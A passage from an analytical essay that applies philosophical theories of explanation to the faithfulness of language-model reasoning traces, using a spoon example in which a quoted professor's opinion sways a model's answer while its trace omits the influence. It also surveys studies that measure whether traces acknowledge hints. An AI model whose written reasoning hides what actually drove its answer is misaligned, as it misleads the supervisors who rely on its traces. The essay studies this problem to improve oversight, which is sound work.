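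Published faithfulness scores seem to mix traces that merely mention a hint with traces that present it as a reason for the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 traces from cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, and used three automatic classifiers to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. They rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful. The lowest figure came from Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The other two classifiers accepted a phrase such as "the professor suggested". When the hint was someone's opinion, the most lenient classifier passed 97.3% of traces and Claude Sonnet 4 only 53.9%. In Lewis's terms, a trace that merely mentions the professor gives stale news to whoever wrote the prompt, because they already know about the professor's remark but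 not whether it belongs to the causal history of the answer.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one measure of faithfulness at a time. Four of the measures involve altering the trace and checking how the answer changes. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in two-thirds of comparisons (96 of 144), which suggests that they measure related but different things.

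Thinness may be especially easy to miss. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had checked every step, and either replaced one step with an illogical one or deleted some of the middle steps. They then asked three AI judges to assess the results. The judges caught between 83% and 95% of the illogical steps, though the one that caught the most also rejected 30% of the sound ones. When 70% of the middle steps were missing, the judges still rated coverage at about 3 out of 4. The judges were 2025 models, and a gap in a proof differs somewhat from a gap in a causal history, but in both cases readers of a smooth text may well assume that nothing is missing.

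Some researchers do divide faithfulness into parts. Barez and colleagues require causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* distinguishes whether a trace contains enough to determine the answer, whether it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and whether the model uses the trace. A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Emmons and colleagues score legibility separately from coverage, so a trace in a language the user can't read could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. This addresses part of Lewis's sixth fault. But they deliberately don't penalise long-winded traces, and none of these schemes penalises telling readers what they already know.

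### How much is enough?

Lewis points out that some questions can be answered completely. If someone asks who committed the murder, "Professor Plum" may be all there is to say. But a complete answer to "Who is Bob Hawke?" would be far too long, and the person asking doesn't need the definitive biography. Lewis thinks why-questions are always like the second one, so every answer to them is partial, with only "a fuzzy line between enough and not enough".

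Hempel compared an explanation that leaves its conditions and laws indefinite to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Someone who has only the note doesn't have the treasure yet. Lewis replies that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure across the sea bed. Nobody will ever find it all, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may be. One of Hempel's deductions does complete a set of causes that together suffice for the event. Lewis sees nothing ideal about that set, because it may include a lot about causes we take for granted and nothing about the ones we are curious about.

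On this view, a critic who calls a trace incomplete must also say what is missing and who needs it. This seems right, and it refutes the argument that a trace can't explain anything because it omits most of the computation.

A supervisor who has to accept or reject a trace may want a sharper line. But even a fuzzy line has clear cases on either side, and the spoon trace is clearly not enough for someone worried about deference to professors. Some of the fuzziness may also come from people using different standards. If Young's classifiers had shared one blurred standard, we would expect them to disagree in both directions. Yet when the hint was someone's opinion, the most lenient classifier passed 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and failed only two that Claude Sonnet 4 passed. This suggests that the two classifiers applied different standards. Stating what the reader wants to know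 would not make the line perfectly sharp, but it should remove disagreements of this kind.

### Can leaving something out improve an explanation?

Lewis thinks that, other things being equal, more correct information is better, all the way up to the whole causal history. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Hilary Putnam's example is a square peg with one-inch sides that won't go through a round hole one inch across. The shapes explain why. A list of the positions of all the molecules in the peg and the board seems a worse explanation as well as a longer one.

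Lewis cites this example himself, under his sixth fault. He can say that the list is a bad way to inform people, because they would struggle to find the shapes in it, but that the information itself is no worse. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* defends an extreme version of this position, on which the explanation of Socrates' death becomes objectively better when we add that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. A person might believe that a god called Dexter gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. The death would puzzle this person until they heard about the left hand. The rest of us are better off without this detail only because our time and interest are limited.

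Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, thinks our omissions are too systematic to be explained by convenience alone. We explain a fire by the dropped cigarette and leave out both the oxygen and the paths of individual molecules. She proposes that the best explanations make an event very robust for how few ways the world might be they exclude. A sentence about the professor would presumably do well by this rule, and the full record of the arithmetic would do badly.

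Lewis might answer that our omissions are regular because most of us know and want similar things. *Concreteness and Abstraction*, a set of experiments on how people rate explanations, gives him some support. One explanation of a landslide included the angle of the slope, 37 degrees, and the share of the hill with vegetation, 13%. Participants preferred detailed explanations to ones with only the critical factors, and they did not rate explanations lower for including causally irrelevant information. These results are also a reason to be careful about letting readers rate traces, since they may reward padding.

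Appeals to convenience work less well against Hitchcock and Woodward's argument in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003). They consider a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets. We can add to the causal history by saying why the plant got that much water, or how the water affected its growth. Or we can give a formula for how the height would vary with the amounts. Hitchcock and Woodward think the formula makes an explanation deeper, and that Lewis's theory misses this. On his account, calling an event a cause only answers the question of what would have happened without it.

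The same is true of the spoons example. We can't tell from "The professor's line caused the answer" what the model would have done if the professor had favoured plastic. Adding who typed the line, when and on what keyboard wouldn't help. If the model replaced all this with "I usually go along with experts quoted in the prompt", and that was true, the trace would be shorter and much more useful.

Lewis's best reply is probably that someone who asks about other professors wants a particular kind of information, and that irrelevant history doesn't provide it, which is the fifth fault on his list. This reply works only if he counts patterns of dependence as explanatory information. Hitchcock and Woodward note that he later defined causation by how a range of changes to one event would change another, which would make this easy. They suspect he would still refuse, because he had excluded laws.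 He would do better to count these patterns, since he already allows information about the structure of a causal history, and dependence connects the events in that structure.

This reply assumes that readers know what they want. A supervisor who has never thought about professors won't ask about them, so a trace could give this supervisor everything they want and still omit what mattered most. Lewis's seventh fault covers part of the problem. If the supervisor assumes that the model reached steel only by thinking about metals, a good explanation would correct that assumption, even though nobody had asked.

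## How does the question asked decide which facts belong in the answer?

People often show what they want to know by how they phrase a question. Lewis points out that one way to do this is to add "rather than" and name an alternative. For example, if someone asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, the answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip. But it doesn't answer this question, because it would still have been a cause if he had gone to Oxford.

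A question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" is contrastive, and Q is its foil. Stress alone can convey a foil. If someone asks a man why he *flew* to Brisbane, he should say that he had too little time to take the train. His reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane don't belong in the answer, since he would have had the same reasons if he had taken the train.

### Lipton's difference condition

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes Lewis's rule to require a cause of what happened (the fact) that would not have been a cause of the alternative (the foil) if the alternative had happened. He then imagines that Monash and Oxford both invited the traveller. The Monash invitation no longer explains why the traveller went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it still satisfies the rule, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

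Revising the rule to ask about kinds of cause instead of particular ones would make it too strict. It would then reject the Monash invitation if an invitation of any sort would have been a cause of going to Oxford. Someone who only goes where he is invited would have needed an invitation to go to Oxford, so the rule would reject the Monash invitation even if Oxford had never invited him.

Lipton proposes a difference condition instead. To explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), we cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding cause in the case of the foil. For example, he went to Monash rather than Oxford because only Monash invited him. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares a case where something happens with a similar case where it doesn't.

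Changing the foil can change the explanation. Suppose there is a famine in India. If we ask why it happened this year rather than in other years, the drought explains it. If we ask why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought, we have to mention that the government had not built up food reserves.

Lipton also explains why a plain "why?" can be so hard to answer. Someone who asks it is in effect asking what would have been different earlier if the event had not happened, and there are usually too many possibilities. If Johnson had not won the race, it might have been because he had trained less, or because another runner was faster. Adding a foil, such as "rather than Christie", specifies which alternative we have in mind. It also holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed.

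### The spoon trace with two foils

Why did the model answer steel rather than wood? The trace contains the statements that metals conduct heat well and that steel is a metal. Wood is not a metal, so if these considerations helped produce the answer, the trace includes a cause that favoured steel and had no counterpart for wood.

Suppose the question is why the model answered steel rather than silver. Silver is a metal too, so the same considerations apply to both. The difference is that the professor's line backed steel, and nothing in the prompt backed silver in the same way. The trace omits this, so its 16 words are incomplete when the foil is silver, though they are complete for the other foil.

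The foil also shortens the list of eight missing items. The electricity supply, the meaning of "conduct" and the rule of inference would have supported the answer "silver" equally well, so we can omit them without judging them unimportant.

The first complication is that the trace mentions cookware, and more cookware is made of steel than of silver, which could be a difference of the right kind. But this was also true when the question didn't include the professor's line, and the model then gave steel a probability of only 0.10. Cookware may have contributed a little, but it can't explain the switch.

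The other complication is that the professor backed steel and not wood, so the professor's line is a difference for that foil as well. Suppose the full probabilities were these:

| | Steel | Silver | Wood | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the professor's line | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With the professor's line | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The professor's line raised steel from ten times as likely as wood to 70 times as likely, and from about a ninth as likely as silver to two and a half times as likely. Lipton leaves open what an explanation must cite when there are several differences. One reasonable rule is that it must include a difference if, without it, the foil would have been at least as likely as the fact. Under this rule, the answer about silver must include the professor's line, but the answer about wood can omit it.

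He also has no general account of which causes "correspond". If the prompt had added that a Harvard professor favoured silver, this would clearly correspond to the Stanford professor's view, as in the case with two invitations. It is less clear whether a quotation from a chemistry textbook would correspond.

The random draw raises a different problem. Lewis, like Railton, thinks that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because the other outcome would have had exactly the same history. On his view, if the draw were truly random, "Why steel?" would have an answer but "Why steel rather than silver?" would not. This seems too strong, because the professor's line made steel much more probable and silver much less so. By Lewis's own definition, the line would therefore not have been a cause of silver, so it is a real difference between the two histories,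 even though a single run also depends on the seed.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, makes questions the basis of a whole theory. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question Q has three parts:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the statement we want explained. X is the contrast class, the set containing the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person asking wants. In the spoon case, the topic is "the model answered steel", and the contrast class might add only "the model answered silver", or a statement for each of the three other options.

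A direct answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A", where Pₖ is the topic and X is the contrast class. Someone who gives this answer claims that Pₖ is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only the claim that A bears the relation R to Pₖ and X.

Two questions can share a topic and a contrast class but differ in the relevance relation R. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are answers to different questions. "Why steel rather than silver?" could likewise be a request for causes or for a justification. The professor's line is a good answer to the request for causes, but the request for a justification has no good answer, because silver conducts heat better. Van Fraassen says that a question does not arise if what we know rules out every answer, and that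 we should then correct the question instead of answering it. A model with this information about silver should do the same. The spoon trace offers reasons for steel as if there were a justification to give.

Naik and Turán (2020) apply the theory to machine learning in *Explanation from Specification*. They suggest that users first specify the relevance relation they have in mind, and that designers then build a program to produce explanations of that kind. A chemist who asks why a network put a molecule in a certain class might want to see the part of the molecule most closely tied to the result, while a lawyer might want arguments for and against.

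Van Fraassen judges an answer A by asking whether it is likely to be true, how far it favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and whether another answer does better or makes it irrelevant. We judge favouring by setting aside our knowledge that the topic is true and seeing how A redistributes the probabilities. He gives no formula, but the topic's odds against its closest rival should rise, and fewer rivals should be that close. Steel's closest rival is silver. The fact that steel is a metal does not raise its odds against silver, but the professor's line raised them from about 0.11 to 2.5.

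An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Suppose steel and silver each had a probability of 0.45, and a note about tarnish reduced silver to 0.05 and steel to 0.40, with the remaining probability split equally between wood and plastic. Steel is slightly less probable than before, but it is now more probable than any other option, so the note helps to explain why the model chose it.

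This standard is more selective than Railton's, which included the herbicide in the explanation of the milkweed's survival. Van Fraassen discusses a similar case in which someone says a poison ivy plant is alive because it was sprayed with defoliant. This is a poor answer because the spraying affected the plant's chances but did not favour life over death. On this view, if the model had answered silver in spite of the professor, its trace could leave the professor out.

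### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen's definition puts no limit on R. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, shows that this lets any truth explain any other. Let A be the fact that it rained in Oslo this morning, and let B be the fact that the model answered steel. Now choose the contrast class and the relevance relation like this:

X = {B, not-B}

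R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

The relation holds only between the rain and this one topic and contrast class, so the question ⟨B, X, R⟩ has exactly one direct answer, which is that the model answered steel because it rained in Oslo. The danger for reasoning traces is that a developer could make every trace complete by defining relevance as whatever the trace mentions.

The objection comes from a paper by Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science. In one of their examples, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day that year, and the relevance relation R is the influence of the stars. A description of the planets' positions would then count as an answer. They argue that if van Fraassen restricts R to avoid such cases, he must accept that a theory can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he rejects.

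Van Fraassen used a short story to show how much explanation depends on context. Normally, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around. In the story, a man kills the maid he loves and builds a tower on the spot. He makes it tall enough that at every sunset its shadow reaches the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow does seem to explain the height. Kitcher replies that it does so only because we learn from it what the builder planned, and his plans caused the height. The story gives no reason to accept a calculation of the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun as an explanation.

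Kitcher and Salmon both turn to Railton for the missing limits. Kitcher suggests that a why-question is genuine only if answering it would give information about an ideal answer, which has to meet objective conditions. For Salmon, the ideal text contains everything objectively relevant, and context determines only which parts are worth mentioning. The rain in Oslo isn't in the ideal text for "steel", so no context can make it an explanation.

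Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend the pragmatic view. Following Alan Richardson, they argue that the objection misreads van Fraassen, who also wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it. Astrology is not an accepted science, so he would reject the question about Kennedy, as his critics do. Lloyd and Anderson add that the ideal text makes no difference in practice, because nobody can look things up in it. To decide whether smoking belongs in the text for a case of lung cancer, we consult our best current theories, just as we would under the pragmatic view.

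The defence seems right about practice, but whoever makes it concedes the most important point here, that the person asking can't make something relevant just by choosing to. If a supervisor asks why the model gave its answer, we can require that R hold only for causes of that answer. Kitcher could accept this rule because it is objective, and van Fraassen because current science supports it. The rule excludes the rain in Oslo and prevents developers from choosing a relation that makes the trace look better than it is.

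### Explanation as communication

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) start from a rule of this kind in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They hold that "because" always reports a cause, and they derive everything else about good explanations from a mathematical model of conversation.

The model has a listener who knows that something happened but not what caused it. He considers several causal stories and gives each a probability. If he takes "E because C" literally, he discards every story in which C was not a cause and rescales the rest. He also has a decision to make, and how well it turns out depends on which story is true. The speaker knows the true story. She picks the sentence that will help a literal listener most, after subtracting the cost of saying and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener, whom they call pragmatic, also considers why she chose that sentence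 and not another. The value of the explanation is then

Goodness = (his expected reward after hearing it) − (his expected reward without it).

One of their examples shows how a pragmatic listener learns more from an explanation than its literal meaning. Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot Charlie's birthday. A friend tells Bob, "Because you were late." Taken literally, Bob learns nothing new from this. But he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since the friend would otherwise have mentioned it.

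People who read traces may make the same inference, and in the spoon case it would mislead them. Suppose a supervisor has to decide whether to remove quoted opinions from future prompts, and thinks the professor's line is equally likely to have tipped the model towards steel or to have had no effect. The right decision earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so the expected reward without an explanation is 0. In fact, the line did tip the model.

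- A trace that cites the professor's line leads to the right decision, so its goodness is 1.
- The actual trace cites only the fact that steel is a metal, which could be a cause in either story. A literal listener learns nothing from it, so the expected reward stays at 0.
- A pragmatic listener reasons that a helpful speaker would have mentioned the professor if the line had mattered. This listener concludes that it didn't, and makes the wrong decision. The goodness is −1, so the trace is worse than no explanation at all.

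Training does little to make a model choose its sentences for a reader's benefit, so the pragmatic listener is wrong to assume a helpful speaker. We can infer very little from a model's failure to mention the professor unless we have separate evidence that it reports such influences.

Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues assume a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and 60% are in areas with a drought. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought (60% of the time), and changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is thatched (10%). The speaker should therefore cite the roof, the rarer cause. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing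 the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (40%), and changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is not thatched (90%). The speaker should then cite the drought, the more common cause.

Earlier experiments had found both patterns in which causes people cite. They had also found that listeners can infer from the cited cause how the causes combine, as the model predicts. Harding and colleagues collected no new data, so their account fits known results but has yet to be tested on new ones.

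Applied to traces, the manipulation game leads to a sensible choice of what to cite. The answer "steel" depended both on the professor's line and on steel being one of the options. Few questions about spoons include a quote from a professor, but many list steel as an option, so a speaker who knew nothing about the reader's plans should cite the professor's line.

The account has limits that matter for supervision. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter paper on the same model, acknowledges that people also ask why when they have no decision to make, as scientists often do. The model also assumes that the listener already has every relevant factor in mind and is unsure only about how they are connected, so it can't yet represent a supervisor who has never thought about professors.

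### Which foil should a trace answer by default?

Most people who read a trace never state a foil. Designers could ask for one, but Naik and Turán note that this may be difficult and, for simplicity, use "something else" as the foil. That foil has the problem Lipton finds in plain questions, because the model could have failed to answer "steel" in many ways.

There are at least three more specific candidates: the runner-up, meaning the second most probable answer; the correct answer; and the answer the model would have given without some feature of the prompt. In the original spoon case, all three are silver. They come apart in two variants:

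| What the professor favours | The model's answer | Runner-up | Correct answer | Answer without the professor's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Steel | Silver | Silver | Silver |
| "Steel or plastic" | Steel | Plastic | Silver | Silver |
| Silver | Silver | Steel | Silver (no contrast) | Silver (no contrast) |

An advantage of the runner-up is that developers can find it without knowing the right answer. They have to sample many traces, because the next word is nearly certain by the time a trace reaches "So the answer is". The weakness of this foil is that it can leave out an influence that favoured both answers. In the second row, the professor's line pushed the model towards both steel and plastic, so it doesn't explain why the model chose one rather than the other, and a trace could answer the question perfectly without mentioning the professor.

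The correct answer is a natural foil for someone who wants to fix a mistake. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete list of causes would be little help to the owner, because many of them also keep the engine running. Knowing why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more useful. But a supervisor often doesn't know the correct answer. And when the model is right, as in the third row, its answer and the foil are the same, so there is no contrast to explain, even if the model would have given whatever answer the professor suggested.

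The third candidate is directly about influence. Lipton finds cases like it awkward for his condition. When a field deflects a particle, the foil is the straight path the particle would have taken without the field, and we have no second particle to compare it with. He says we would ideally compare a case with itself, changed in one respect, but we normally have to settle for a similar case. Researchers can come much closer to this ideal with a language model by running the same weights on the same prompt with one line removed, as experiments on cues routinely do.

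A prompt has countless features, and someone has to choose which to remove. The smoking car example suggests that the foil could be the answer the model would have given to the bare question. Here, that is the question and the four options, without anyone's opinion about them. The professor's line then counts as an interference, like the field. Supervisors have to judge what belongs to the question, since an instruction to consider only metals would be part of it, but they can do this before they read any traces.

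For supervision, this seems the best default. It picks out silver in the first two rows, and it works when nobody knows the correct answer. But it is hard for the model to apply, because the model can't rerun itself while it writes and may be unable to predict what it would have said otherwise. It also fails in the third row, where the bare question leads to the same answer. The runner-up is the better foil there, because an answer to "Why silver rather than steel?" can still include both the professor's line and the fact that silver conducts heat better.

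## Which causes make a difference that a trace should report?

A foil narrows the search to whatever distinguishes two outcomes, but we still have to decide what counts as a real difference. Much of what goes into producing an answer doesn't affect which answer it is. This is especially obvious in a language model, where every token of the prompt enters the arithmetic. The question mark at the end of the question about spoons changed a huge number of activations, but nobody would want a trace to report it.

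### Involved but irrelevant

In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) collected explanations that fail because they cite something irrelevant. In one, John Jones avoided becoming pregnant last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does that avoids pregnancy. In another, which Salmon took from Henry Kyburg, a sample of salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves. Both explanations are valid arguments with true premises and rely on a generalisation, so they seem to meet Hempel's conditions. But the pills and the spell are irrelevant, because men don't become pregnant anyway and salt dissolves in water without a spell.

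The pills do have some effects on Jones, whose body absorbs and processes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with Christopher Hitchcock's example of a cue that leaves chalk on a billiard ball. The ball carries the chalk until it hits another ball, but only the balls' masses and velocities affect where they go next. So we can follow a causal process from start to finish without learning which of its features mattered to the outcome. In the same way, we can have the full record of a model's arithmetic without learning which parts of it mattered to the output.

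Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". An unnecessary line doesn't invalidate a proof, so readers can skip one if they treat a trace as a derivation. But if they treat the trace as a report of the model's reasoning, they will mistake that line for one of the model's reasons.

### Statistical relevance and screening off

Salmon's remedy was to require that explanatory facts change the probability of what they explain. Within a population A, the attribute C is statistically relevant to B if

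P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Taking the pill is relevant to pregnancy in a population of men and women, but not among men, because their probability of pregnancy is 0 whether they take it or not. Being a man therefore screens off the pill from pregnancy, which means that once we know someone is a man, knowing whether he takes the pill doesn't change the probability that he is pregnant.

On this model, an explanation consists of the probability of the outcome in the whole population, its probability in each relevant group, and the group to which the case belongs. Take a population of runs of the spoon question, half of them with the professor's line. The explanation of "steel" is then:

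- The probability of steel across all the runs is 0.40.
- It is 0.70 in runs with the professor's line and 0.10 in runs without it.
- This run had the line.

This is more informative than the actual trace, but it would not satisfy Salmon. He required groups that no further relevant factor divides, and the seed divides these into runs certain to give steel and runs certain not to. He also accepted that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. Without the seed, the list above would explain an answer of silver equally well.

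A more serious difficulty is that different causal structures can produce the same statistics. Suppose that a model's activations settle on steel, and that once we know this, reading the trace gives us no further information about the answer. The sentences about metals may have led the activations to settle, and the settled activations then produced the answer. Alternatively, the activations may have settled first and then produced both the sentences and the answer. The settled activations screen off the trace from the answer in both cases, but the trace helped to produce the answer only in the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon came to think that statistical relevance explains nothing without information about the causal processes that connect the factors.

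### Interventions and what-if questions

We can often tell these two structures apart by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Woodward bases his theory on this kind of test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises. In his theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that affects E, if at all, only through C.

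The last condition is easy to break. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone who tests the effect of water on a plant with a high-pressure hose, which also damages the plant. Deleting the professor's line is a similarly flawed test of deference, because it removes both the professor's authority and an extra mention of steel. A cleaner test would keep the sentence but replace "A Stanford professor" with "A passer-by". If that made steel less probable, the professor's standing must have mattered.

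An explanation should also let us answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. The pills fail this test, since Jones would not have become pregnant whatever he took. Some explanations let us answer more of these questions than others. Galileo's law relates how far an object falls to how long it takes, but it works only near the earth's surface. Newton's laws also cover other planets, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, which Galileo's law treats as fixed. Similarly, "I go along with professors" might hold only for prompts that contain no measurements. If so, a model that wrote "I go along with professors unless the prompt gives measurements" would give a deeper explanation.

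### What a derivation can do without

Michael Strevens's *Mackie Remixed* (2007) builds a test for difference-making on an idea from John Mackie. A cause of an event belongs to some set of true conditions that together guarantee the event, but the other conditions in the set would not guarantee it without that cause. The test involves no comparison with other cases.

This idea is useful when a cause has a backup. Suppose an imperial prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it, while the sultan's mother stands by with another cannonball and would certainly have broken the jar if he had failed. On Strevens's account, the prince's throw made a difference, even though the jar would have broken without it. His throw, the ball's clear path, the jar's position and the laws of physics together guarantee that the jar breaks, and without the throw the remaining conditions don't. The set needn't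 include anything about the sultan's mother. For Strevens, removing a condition means saying nothing about it, which is different from supposing it false.

Prompts can contain backups too. Suppose the spoon prompt also had the line "Answer key: steel", and that either line was enough to produce that answer. Deleting either line alone would not change the answer, so an experimenter who tried one deletion at a time would conclude that neither line mattered. On Mackie's rule, both are causes. The experimenter could reach the same verdict by deleting the answer key first and then testing the professor's line, so this is a problem for careless experiments more than for Woodward's theory.

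In his book *Depth*, Strevens adds that we should weaken the remaining conditions as far as we can while they still guarantee the outcome. If a rock breaks a window, its exact path affects where each shard lands, but its approximate weight and speed are enough to guarantee that the window breaks. An article about the book in The Montreal Review, also titled *Depth*, gives the example of collisions between gas molecules, which influence the gas but make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law. We have to stop weakening the conditions before they lump together quite different processes, such as "a rock or a sonic boom".

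In the spoon run where the draw was 0.42, the conditions are the prompt, the weights and the draw. We can weaken the condition on the draw to "below 0.70". The professor's line has to stay, because without it steel might have been the result only for draws up to 0.10.

A draw of 0.05 gives steel even without the line. But it is also below 0.70, and a draw below 0.70 guarantees steel with the line but not without it. Taken literally, Mackie's rule therefore makes the line a cause of every steel answer, including those that would have been the same without it. That seems too broad. Strevens's fuller procedure might avoid this by preferring a different set of conditions, such as a draw below 0.10 and no mention of the line. But according to a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he never says how to measure generality, cohesion and accuracy, the qualities this choice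 depends on.

### The eight omissions

Here are the results of the three tests for each item missing from the spoon trace, in a run with a draw of 0.42. For the relevance test, the population is all runs of one finished model on the spoon question, with and without the professor's line.

| Missing item | Relevance (Salmon) | What-if (Woodward) | Derivation (Strevens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor's remark | Matters | Matters | Matters |
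| Silver conducts heat better than steel | Doesn't: true in every run | Doesn't: the weights are already fixed | Doesn't |
| The meaning of "conduct" | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| The rule of inference | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| The internal operations | Don't, given the prompt and weights | Some matter | Matter, in outline |
| The random draw | Matters | Matters | Matters, as "below 0.70" |
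| The training data | Don't: the same in every run | Matter | Matter only if the derivation starts before training |
| The electricity supply | Doesn't: on in every run | Matters | Matters, as "enough power" |

The conductivity of silver fails every test, even though it is what makes the answer wrong. If silver became a poor conductor tonight, the model would give the same answer tomorrow. But whether the model took silver's conductivity into account may have mattered, and we could test this by adding "Silver conducts heat better than steel" to the prompt. If silver then became the likely answer, a trace stating that the model had not compared the two metals would be reporting something that made a difference.

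The tests give different results for training and electricity because they compare different things. If we added models with other training data to the population, the data would become statistically relevant, and if we added cases with power cuts, so would the electricity. The relevance test therefore depends heavily on which population someone chooses. The what-if test counts anything that somebody could change, even if changing it would take months of retraining. That makes the what-if test less arbitrary, but it includes too much for a short trace.

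Adding silver as the foil removes the electricity supply from the list, but not the training data, because different data could have led to silver. A separate problem is how far we can abstract from the internal operations.

The what-if test with a foil seems the best of these for a supervisor, because it finds the professor's line, doesn't depend on an arbitrary population, and concerns how the model would behave in other cases. Strevens's test is a useful check when a prompt may contain backups.

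Leaving out every cause that a later one screens off would shorten the list, but it would let a trace omit far too much, as a recent definition of completeness shows. The weights screen off the training data, for example, because once we know the weights, also knowing the data doesn't help us predict the model's answer.

### Does a complete trace screen off the prompt?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines completeness for a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. The trace is complete if

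I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the prompt would reduce our uncertainty about the answer if we already had the trace. When it is zero, the trace screens off the prompt from the answer, as the paper points out. With this measure, Salmon's relation becomes a matter of degree.

The paper's other two requirements are sufficiency, meaning that the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and necessity, meaning that altering the trace would alter the answer. A justification the model made up after reaching its answer could be sufficient without being necessary.

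To estimate completeness and necessity, the researchers stopped a model from reading either the prompt or the trace when it produced its answer, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They also measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each. They tried these measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures and the measure of sufficiency ranked the two models in the same order as the judges, but the measure of necessity based on hiding the trace reversed the order. The agreement is weak support for the measures, since a measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck.

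We can see what the definition allows by extending the spoon case. Take only the first two sentences of the trace, because the third, "So the answer is steel", would settle the answer whatever came before it. Suppose an experimenter can paste these two sentences under a prompt with or without the professor's line, or paste in the reasoning that the model writes when nobody mentions a professor. The probabilities of steel, again invented, are:

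| | Reasoning written without the remark | Reasoning that the remark induced |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the remark** | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Prompt with the remark** | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The remark raises the probability of steel from 0.10 to 0.70, mostly by changing the reasoning the model writes. If we delete the remark but keep that reasoning, the probability falls no lower than 0.55. How we divide the remark's effect into direct and indirect parts matters for experiments on cues.

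Now suppose that, given the induced reasoning, the remark is equally likely to be present or absent. The probability of steel is then 0.625, the average of 0.55 and 0.70. If we care only whether the answer is steel, our uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 0.954 when p is 0.625. If we also learned whether the remark was there, our average uncertainty would be

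½ [H(0.70) + H(0.55)] = ½ (0.881 + 0.993) = 0.937.

The difference is about 0.017 bits. If we didn't have the trace, and the model always wrote the reasoning that goes with its prompt, learning about the remark would give us 0.296 bits. So the trace removes about 94% of the information that the remark carries about the answer. By this measure, the trace is nearly complete with respect to the remark, although it never mentions a professor.

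This happens because a near cause screens off a distant one. Once we know that a kitchen is full of smoke, learning that someone left a pan on the stove doesn't help us work out whether the alarm went off, although the pan still explains the alarm. Similarly, if the remark had affected the answer only through the reasoning, so that steel had a probability of 0.70 with the induced reasoning under either prompt, the mutual information would be exactly zero. The trace would count as perfectly complete even though the model wrote it only because of the remark.

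The figure also depends on how often the remark and the reasoning occur together. If the remark were present nine times in ten when the model wrote these sentences, the information would fall to about 0.006 bits. If the model never wrote them without the remark, it would fall to zero, because anyone who knew the model's habits could infer the remark from the sentences, though most readers don't know those habits. Even 0.017 bits is less trivial than it sounds, since the difference between 0.55 and 0.70 would change about 15 answers in every hundred.

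### How its authors might reply

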